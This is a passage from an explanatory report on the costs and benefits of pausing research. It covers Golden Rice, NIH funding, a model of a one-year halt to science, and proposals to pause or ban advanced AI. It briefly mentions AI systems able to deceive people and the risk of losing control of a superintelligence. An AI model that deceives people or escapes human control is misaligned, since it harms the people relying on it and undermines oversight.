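| 2007 | $327 million | 0.7 million |
| 2009 | $191 million | 0.4 million |
| 2012 or later | None | None |

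Judging by the trial results, the last row looks closest to what happened, but regulation may have been one reason the rice wasn't ready. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had taken the 2002 date from experienced breeders and genetic engineers, and that the rules had slowed the breeding itself. Engineers cannot fully control where new genes land in a plant's DNA, and regulators approve one such insertion at a time, so breeders had to cross a single approved insertion into each local variety. Testing many insertions in parallel would have raised the chance of success, but regulatory costs made this very expensive.

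The dwarfed Indian plants give this argument some support, since an insertion elsewhere might not have damaged that gene. *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines* describes field tests of a different insertion, in which the plants yielded as much as the parent varieties and contained enough beta-carotene to supply 30 to 50 percent of the average vitamin A requirement. We can only guess how much sooner breeders would have found this insertion under looser rules. The $707 million is best read as the most the delay could have cost by 2012 under the pessimistic scenario. Wesseler and Zilberman describe the case as a numerical example for their method.

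Other inputs could raise the estimate. Under the earlier study's optimistic scenario, the $1.7 billion becomes $11.6 billion, which implies a delay cost of about $4.8 billion. However, the model includes no cost to farmers if the rice yields less, and it assumes that they would adopt it steadily after approval, which Stone and Glover doubt. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, reports in *GM golden rice could save a million kids a year* that the Philippines allowed commercial growing in 2021 and that farmers then planted only limited amounts.

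### Drugs that a smaller NIH might have lost

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40 percent. That September, Pierre Azoulay of MIT, Matt Clancy and two other economists published a paper in *Science* examining what would have happened to new drugs if the agency's past budgets had been that much smaller.

NIH reviewers score grant applications, and the agency uses the scores to decide which to fund. The economists labeled the lowest-ranked 40 percent of grants awarded from 1980 to 2007 "at risk", meaning a smaller NIH would probably not have funded them. They assumed an equal cut at every NIH institute, which Ars Technica's *Study* (2025) calls a big simplification. They searched the patents on 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 for links to those grants. The sample included only small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, so it left out vaccines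 and treatments made of living cells. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* gives the results for several definitions of a link.

| Link between the drug's patents and the NIH | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Cite at least one NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59.4% |
| Cite at least one paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 11.7% |
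| Directly acknowledge funding from an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5% |

The study became known for the figure in the second row, more than half of all drugs. That figure is high partly because a drug counts if its patents cite even one paper from an at-risk grant. If a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers, and each has a 40 percent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. In the data, 286 of the 331 drugs that cite NIH research, or 86 percent, also cite at-risk research. So the second row mainly shows that most drug patents cite several NIH-funded papers.

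A citation also doesn't prove that a drug needed the cited research. Inventors and patent examiners cite papers as background, for comparison or to show what others have already done. If the NIH had refused a grant, the scientist might have found other money, or another laboratory might have made the discovery a little later. The economists accept this, and Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis seriously "even if they don't take it literally" (*'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut*).

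The study counts drugs but does not estimate the loss in money or years. That loss depends on how many drugs needed the grants and whether they would otherwise have been delayed or never developed. If the 286 drugs in the second row would never have existed, the loss is 286 drugs. If they would all have arrived two years late, the delay formula gives a loss of 5.8 percent of their value at a 3 percent discount rate, equivalent to losing about 17 drugs. If only the 14 drugs with direct funding depended on the grants, and they too would have arrived two years late, the loss is less than one drug. These estimates use the same data but differ by a factor of up to about 350.

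The strictest count is probably too low. Most basic research is never mentioned in a patent's funding statement, even when a drug could not exist without it. Brian Druker, who developed the leukaemia drug Gleevec, told Fierce Biotech that the work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded discoveries. The patent search also leaves out papers that influenced a drug through other papers, grants awarded after 2007, and young scientists who would have left research. The share of drugs with direct NIH funding, 7.1 percent including grants that were not at risk, is slightly below comparable counts. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved* found 10.9 percent for drugs approved from 2010 to 2019.

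Budget cuts and pauses also stop different projects. A cut removes the projects that reviewers rated lowest in every field, while a pause removes both the best and the worst projects in one field. The same patent search could still help assess a pause. For recombinant DNA, a researcher could look for drugs whose patents cite work with mammalian genes, which the 1976 guidelines held back for about two and a half years, and then estimate when that work would have appeared without the guidelines.

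### A year without science

Clancy, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, put a price on the dangers of science as well as its benefits in his 2023 model. He compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. The pause makes people slightly poorer and less healthy later on, but it also delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when advances in biology would let small groups make viruses deadlier than natural ones.

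One model illustrates the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. Discoveries take decades to spread, so only the grandchild benefits from a year of science now. That year improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125 percent through higher income and about 0.261 percent through a longer lifespan. But it also exposes the child to one more year of danger, with an extra chance d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are at stake. The year of science is worthwhile if 2d is less than the combined benefit of 0.386 percent, or d is below about 0.19 percent.

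The full model covers the whole world population. Its main assumptions are:

- A one-year pause lowers growth in income per person from 1 percent to 0.75 percent for one year, after which growth recovers but the lost ground does not.
- Science accounts for 56 percent of the fall in death rates.
- The benefits take 74 years to arrive, 20 to turn discoveries into technology and 54 for the technology to reach an average person.
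- The perils begin in about 15 years.
- Each year there is a 2 percent chance that past trends stop being a guide to the future, mostly because AI might transform society.

With these inputs, the break-even value of d, the extra yearly risk of death, is 0.13 to 0.15 percent. Clancy took his estimates of the actual risk from the forecasting tournament between specialists and superforecasters. The median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100 at 10.25 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 4 percent. He converted answers like these into an extra yearly risk of death of 0.0385 percent for the specialists and 0.0021 percent for the superforecasters. That is equivalent to adding the 2021 death toll of COVID-19 every two and a half years for the specialists, and every 48 years for the superforecasters. Both risks are well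 below break-even, so on deaths alone the model favours continuing science.

Clancy expresses the benefit as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. In his simpler model, a dollar spent on science does 326 times as much good using the superforecasters' figures and 239 times as much using the specialists'. In a version where gains in life expectancy gradually slow down, which he thinks is more realistic, the multiples are 68 and 48. The slowdown cuts the benefit to about a fifth, but it remains positive. The starting date of the perils hardly matters, since moving it from 15 years away to next year would lower the specialists' multiple in the simpler model only from 239 to 227.

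Once extinction is considered, whether a pause is better depends on how much the future is worth. Clancy derives a yearly risk of extinction from engineered pathogens of about 1 in 4,400 from the specialists' forecasts and 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters'. A year of science then also brings forward a small chance of losing the whole future, which he values in years of the present world population's welfare. Depending on the health model, pausing is better if the future is worth more than 95 to 472 such years on the specialists' figures, or more than 19,000 to 91,000 on the superforecasters'.

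The value of the future depends mostly on the discount rate. The table uses Clancy's formula for a future with a constant population and 1 percent income growth, and varies only the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value of the future, in years of present welfare | Specialists' forecasts | Superforecasters' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62 | Continue science | Continue science |
| 1.1% | 132 | Depends on the health model | Continue science |
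| 0.2% | 1,750 | Pause | Continue science |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | Pause | Depends on the health model |

The 1.1 percent rate comes from US government guidance on the very long run, and another Open Philanthropy report used 0.2 percent. At 0.2 percent, the decision depends entirely on which group of forecasters is right.

Clancy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are right. The tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did so most accurately gave lower risks of extinction. The third of participants most worried about AI also put the chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 percent, against 0.01 percent among the least worried third, which suggests general pessimism rather than expertise. His last piece of evidence is weaker. Experts surveyed for a 2014 report gave forecasts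 that implied about 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, using the midpoints of their ranges, and there was apparently one. But if 2.75 had been the right average, there would still have been about a one in four chance of one attack or none.

He also allows for a 50 percent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late, and a 50 percent chance that faster science would shorten the perils by producing defences sooner. Together these leave about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He declines to multiply that chance by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. If he did, the expected loss at a 0.2 percent discount rate would cancel about a sixth of the benefit of science in his simpler model and about four-fifths in the more realistic one. At 0.05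 percent it would outweigh the benefit in both.

### Pausing one field instead of all of them

Clancy's model evaluates a one-year pause of all science, which nobody has proposed. Governments have stopped particular experiments, and the case for that can be much stronger. Suppose a single field does 1 percent of all science, brings 1 percent of the benefits, and supplies all the knowledge that makes engineered pandemics possible. Pausing only that field would also delay the perils by a year, but would sacrifice a hundredth as much benefit. In the more realistic model, the break-even risk would fall from 0.13 percent to about 0.0013 percent. That is below even the superforecasters' estimate, so the pause would be worthwhile without counting the risk of extinction.

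The result depends on whether anybody can separate the dangerous field from the rest. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to be kept apart for long. If the knowledge also came from neighbouring fields or from countries that did not pause, a narrow pause would not delay it much. Clancy generally advises treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, but he accepts that some fields, such as gain-of-function research, need an exception.

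### Checking the models against a real pause

None of these models has been tested against an actual pause. Wesseler and Zilberman had to forecast the health benefits of Golden Rice because nobody in India was eating it. The other scenarios, a 40 percent cut to the NIH's budget between 1980 and 2007 and a one-year worldwide halt to science, never happened.

The stem cell limits show what such a test might find. An economist who assumed that treatments would be delayed for as long as the limits lasted would have predicted a loss of about 20 percent of the treatments' value, roughly six times the highest loss that the citation studies imply. Models of other pauses probably also overstate the loss if they leave out displacement and catch-up.

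None of the main studies of the four pauses is a full cost-benefit analysis. Furman and colleagues estimated missing citations, Huang and Jong counted company projects, and Walters gave a figure in years for recombinant DNA. Gryphon Scientific came closest, because the government asked it to assess both the risks and the benefits of gain-of-function research. But it studied the research rather than the pause, and it stated most of the risks only in relative terms. It assessed the benefits by judging which experiments had no substitute. Because the risks and benefits had no common unit, officials could not subtract one from the other.

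## What the evidence can and cannot say about pausing AI

Without a full cost-benefit analysis, evidence from the four earlier pauses can't settle whether to pause AI, but some of it can help. Which evidence is useful depends on the kind of AI pause, and people have proposed several.

### The pauses people have proposed

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with about 31,800 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that other AI research and products already on the market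 could continue. No leading developer announced a pause.

In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses human reasoning. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. The 2015 gene-editing summit set almost the same conditions for germline editing. In both cases, nobody has the job of deciding whether the conditions have been met.

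In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a defined level of dangerous ability before the company had the safeguards for it. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The governance researchers Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had always been conditional, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards in some cases if rivals lacked them. Anthropic's main reason for dropping it was that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful developers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

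On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026). The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to back the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). But none of them had promised to stop anything, and within four days the industry was divided over a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

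Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face 20 years in prison. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people. Depending on how the agency interprets that phrase, the ban could cover models already in use.

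In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration privately asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced tighter access to the findings but no pause.

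### Who would have to stop

The stem cell limits, the 2014 virus pause and the recombinant DNA guidelines all worked through public funding. Governments don't have that control over the most advanced AI, because private companies pay for it. The American budget clause on edited embryos is a closer precedent, since it blocks clinical trials whoever funds them. But it works because the law already requires FDA approval, and Sanders and Casar would have to create an equivalent agency first. The administration may already have some of that power out of public view, since VandeHei reports that it has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

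Grace found that companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, although the guidelines did not bind companies. This is encouraging for safety rules but less so for a pause, because the guidelines let companies keep working towards a product and a pause would not. Paul Berg told Grace that commercial prospects ended interest in banning the research, and that scientists should find common cause with the public before companies get involved. It is too late to do that for AI, because companies are already involved.

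AI developers' incentives are a bigger obstacle to a pause than their number. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small, but very few companies build the most advanced AI models, and their leaders could endorse a slowdown in a day. However, each company would gain by continuing while the others stopped, and Donald Trump has described AI as a race that the United States must win against China. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

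An agreement to pause AI would need some way to detect cheating. Training the largest models takes a great deal of computing power, and the 2023 signatories wanted governments to track large pools of it. That should be easier than finding a flask of altered bacteria. Knowing what the computers are doing is harder, and researchers can improve algorithms without a special facility. The cryptography episode gives little reason to rely on self-reporting, because the companies' talks with the government stayed secret for months and outsiders still cannot tell who complied. In 2018 several scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan, and their disapproval did not stop him.

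Rivals could also close the gap quickly. For example, if only the makers of the most advanced models stopped for six months and everyone else kept up their pace, developers who started three months behind would catch up halfway through the pause, and those who started six months behind would catch up at the end. Catching up might take longer, because followers learn from the leaders and would have less to copy.

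In stem cell research, foreign laboratories and a later American recovery made up some of the lost work, which reduced the harm to patients. If lost AI work were made up in the same way, a pause meant to prevent harm would be less effective.

### What would happen while the work stopped

Computer hardware would keep accumulating during a pause unless the pause covered hardware too. Suppose the computing power available to developers doubles every six months, and they train no larger models for a year. When they resume, they have four times as much computing power as before. If they use it all at once, the next model could be about as powerful as it would have been without the pause, but nobody would have had experience with the models in between. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress.

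The earlier pauses had no close equivalent to the jump in capability that could follow an AI pause. Biologists got better plasmids while the recombinant DNA rules were in force, but a year without virus experiments did not make the next experiment four times as powerful. AI developers could avoid the jump by resuming in steps, but that would lengthen the delay and raise its cost.

Much also depends on whether people can study the danger during a pause. In recombinant DNA and germline editing, the informative tests happened because the restrictions allowed them. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would also have let researchers go on examining GPT-4. A pause might even help studies that are too slow for the present pace of AI development. Anthropic (2026) gives an example involving biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly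 that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If the newest models stayed the same for a year, a trial could end while its results still applied to them.

Bostrom, by contrast, expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the powerful system to test, and only moderately while they work on weaker predecessors. If so, an early pause adds time when it helps safety research least. This is an assumption, though the polyoma experiment gives it some support, because scientists could settle their fear about a technique only by using it.

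The request to pause cryptography research is unusual because the research studies the hazard itself. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so pausing the search for them would leave them in place. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that early discovery gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The case for the pause is that somebody could steal the work, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China might. A short pause is easier to justify here than in most cases because newer encryption standards do not share the weaknesses. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. That would be a sensible end point for the pause, though nobody has announced one.

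Some harms from AI would be reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, just as nobody can recall a virus that has spread. Losing control of a superintelligence might be permanent. The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to wait and learn, but delay can also do irreversible harm, because people will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured.

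### How each side uses the precedents

The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that "society has hit pause on other technologies" and gave human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. These examples show that societies can restrain research, but they are weak evidence that societies can restrain AI, because the restraints were narrow or the fields were small. The 2014 virus pause, for example, affected about 21 projects and exempted ten of them.

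Casar relies on a different precedent, objecting that companies in no other industry set safety commitments according to their own tolerance for risk. That is an argument for licensing products, as governments do with drugs, and it supports the permanent agency in his bill better than it supports the pause that would come first.

Of the sceptics, Bostrom lists the most ways a pause could backfire. The four earlier cases are relevant to several of his worries, though he does not argue from them.

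| Bostrom's worry | Nearest evidence from earlier pauses |
|---|---|
| Work moves to less careful places | Stem cell research grew abroad, but the studies could not show that the American limits caused it |
| Rules add bureaucracy without reducing risk | The recombinant DNA rules barely changed for two and a half years, and later tests found little danger in most of the work |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | The virus pause ended, 26 months late; Congress has renewed the clause on edited embryos since 2015 |
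| A pause that proves needless discredits later warnings | Evidence against: Berg and Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter, joined the 2015 appeal on germline editing |
| Hardware piles up and causes a sudden jump | None |
| Work shifts to the military | None |

The well-known pauses are not a random sample. Grace notes that the steps taken around Asilomar mostly achieved their immediate goals, unsurprisingly, since she had picked steps that turned out to matter. Herzog and Parson call the literature on moratoria "strikingly thin". Only five of their cases concern science and technology, yet they found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering alone. A pause that never began has no effects to study, so failed proposals drop out of the record, as the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause would.

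Studying only the pauses that governments adopted probably makes pauses look cheaper and easier than they are. Suppose people propose pauses in 40 fields, at costs spread evenly between nothing and $10 billion, and governments adopt only the cheapest ten. Those ten will cost about $1.25 billion on average, compared with $5 billion for all 40. A pause in AI would be unusually expensive, so the record of adopted pauses is a particularly poor guide to its cost. The record could either overstate or understate the harm that pauses averted, because a pause that worked leaves no accident for people to remember.

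Some of the contrasts Grace drew between Asilomar and AI in 2015 have since faded. She found that eminent biologists had led the call for caution, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. She also found that Asilomar dealt with immediate dangers, while people worried about AI were looking at least 15 years ahead. By late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and some employees of AI companies had endorsed the Sanders bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The encryption weaknesses are also an immediate problem.

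### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Economists have measured the effects of one restriction on AI. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it on 28 April.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, such as Tor.

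The quick recovery suggests that users got around the ban, though programmers may also have gone back to their old methods or caught up on postponed work. The size of the first drop is less certain. In a later study with data on more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These findings are hard to reconcile with all Italian programmers losing half their output.

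Italy's ban took an existing tool away from its users for four weeks and did not stop any research. Under the pause proposed in 2023, everyone would have kept the tools they had, and the losses would have come later, from the delay of better ones. The Italian result therefore cannot serve as an estimate of the losses from a research pause. It is more relevant to bills that would keep a new model off the market in one country, where users could try to reach it from abroad.

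### Models of AI delay

There has been no AI pause to measure, so economists and philosophers have modelled whether to pause. Matt Clancy's model covers a pause in all science, while others cover AI alone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction.

While the AI runs, consumption grows at a yearly rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that everybody dies. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of running the AI raises later consumption by a proportion g, and puts at risk lives worth v with probability δ. Society should therefore keep going while g is greater than δv, and stop when:

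**v = g/δ**

With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, that is when v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches ten. Jones starts with v at six. As people get richer, v rises, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Stop after | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
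|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

In Jones's basic model, the best policy ranges from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to stopping within three years, even though the growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in every case. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk rises a great deal if AI also helps people live longer. Jones's basic model also assumes that nobody learns anything from stopping and that the yearly risk never falls. It addresses how much danger is worth accepting, and is of little help in judging a six-month pause for safety research.

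Bostrom includes safety progress in his analysis. He considers only people alive today and assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives people a longer expected life when the chance x that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

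If waiting makes AI safer, the question is when to launch. A person may die during a year's wait, so ignoring discounting, the wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly death rate. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years implies a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. If a launch today had a 20 percent chance of disaster, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut that chance to below 18 percent.

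A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for judging a short pause. It gives the right average lifespan but greatly overstates deaths in the next few years, which makes short pauses look more harmful than they are. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to anything below 19.4 percent.

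In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years once it exists but before full deployment. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted nearly the opposite, to stop before developers trained the next system. Bostrom's result depends largely on his assumption that safety research speeds up once the technology exists. His plan also requires developers to pause when they have the most to gain by going ahead, and Anthropic's withdrawn promise is a reason to doubt that they would.

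Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose possible loss is the main reason many people favour long delays, and he says that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. An earlier work, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. If so, the people who decide when to launch may tolerate more danger than everyone else would want.

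### The break-even condition

A simpler calculation covers any pause. Let H be the size of the feared harm, p its probability without a pause and p′ its probability with one. The expected loss is pH without the pause and C + p′H with it, where C is what the pause costs. The pause is worthwhile if C + p′H is less than pH, which means:

**p − p′ > C/H**

A pause is worth its cost, C, only if it lowers the probability of a harm of size H by more than C/H. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year forever and that a six-month pause delays all of them by six months. At a 3 percent discount rate, C is about $0.5 trillion, or about $0.25 trillion if developers later recover half the lost time.

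| Feared harm (H) | Reduction needed, no time recovered | Reduction needed, half the time recovered |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 5 percentage points | 2.5 points |
| $100 trillion | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.05 points | 0.025 points |

The same calculation can be done with lives. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all the deaths that Bostrom counts, about 31 million people would die because of a six-month delay. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation as it lost. Nobody expects AI to end every death at once, so this overstates the deaths a delay would cause.

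The reduction p − p′ is the product of three numbers: the probability of the harm without a pause (p), the share of the hazard that the pause covers (s), and the share of the covered hazard that it permanently removes (f). If p is 5 percent, s is 60 percent and f is 10 percent, the pause lowers the probability by 0.3 percentage points. For a harm of $100 trillion, that reduction is enough to justify the pause if developers recover half the lost time, but not if they recover none.

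| Term | What earlier pauses tell us | What remains unknown for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | The lost time is often shorter than the pause | The size of AI's benefits; the effect of stored-up hardware |
| Share covered (s) | Small groups mostly complied; funding limits missed private and foreign work | Whether rivals close behind the leaders would stop |
| Share removed for good (f) | It depends on the research people do during the pause | How fast AI safety research reduces the risk |
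| Probability and size of harm (p and H) | Almost nothing | Both |

The past cases are most useful for estimating C, but C matters less as the feared harm grows. For a harm of $10 trillion, recovering half the lost time lowers the required reduction in risk from 5 percentage points to 2.5, which could decide whether a pause is justified. For human extinction, C/H is tiny either way, and the dispute is mostly over whether a pause would lower the risk at all. If a pause moved the work to less careful developers, or ended in a sudden jump to far more powerful systems, p′ would be higher than p and the pause would be a mistake even if it cost nothing.
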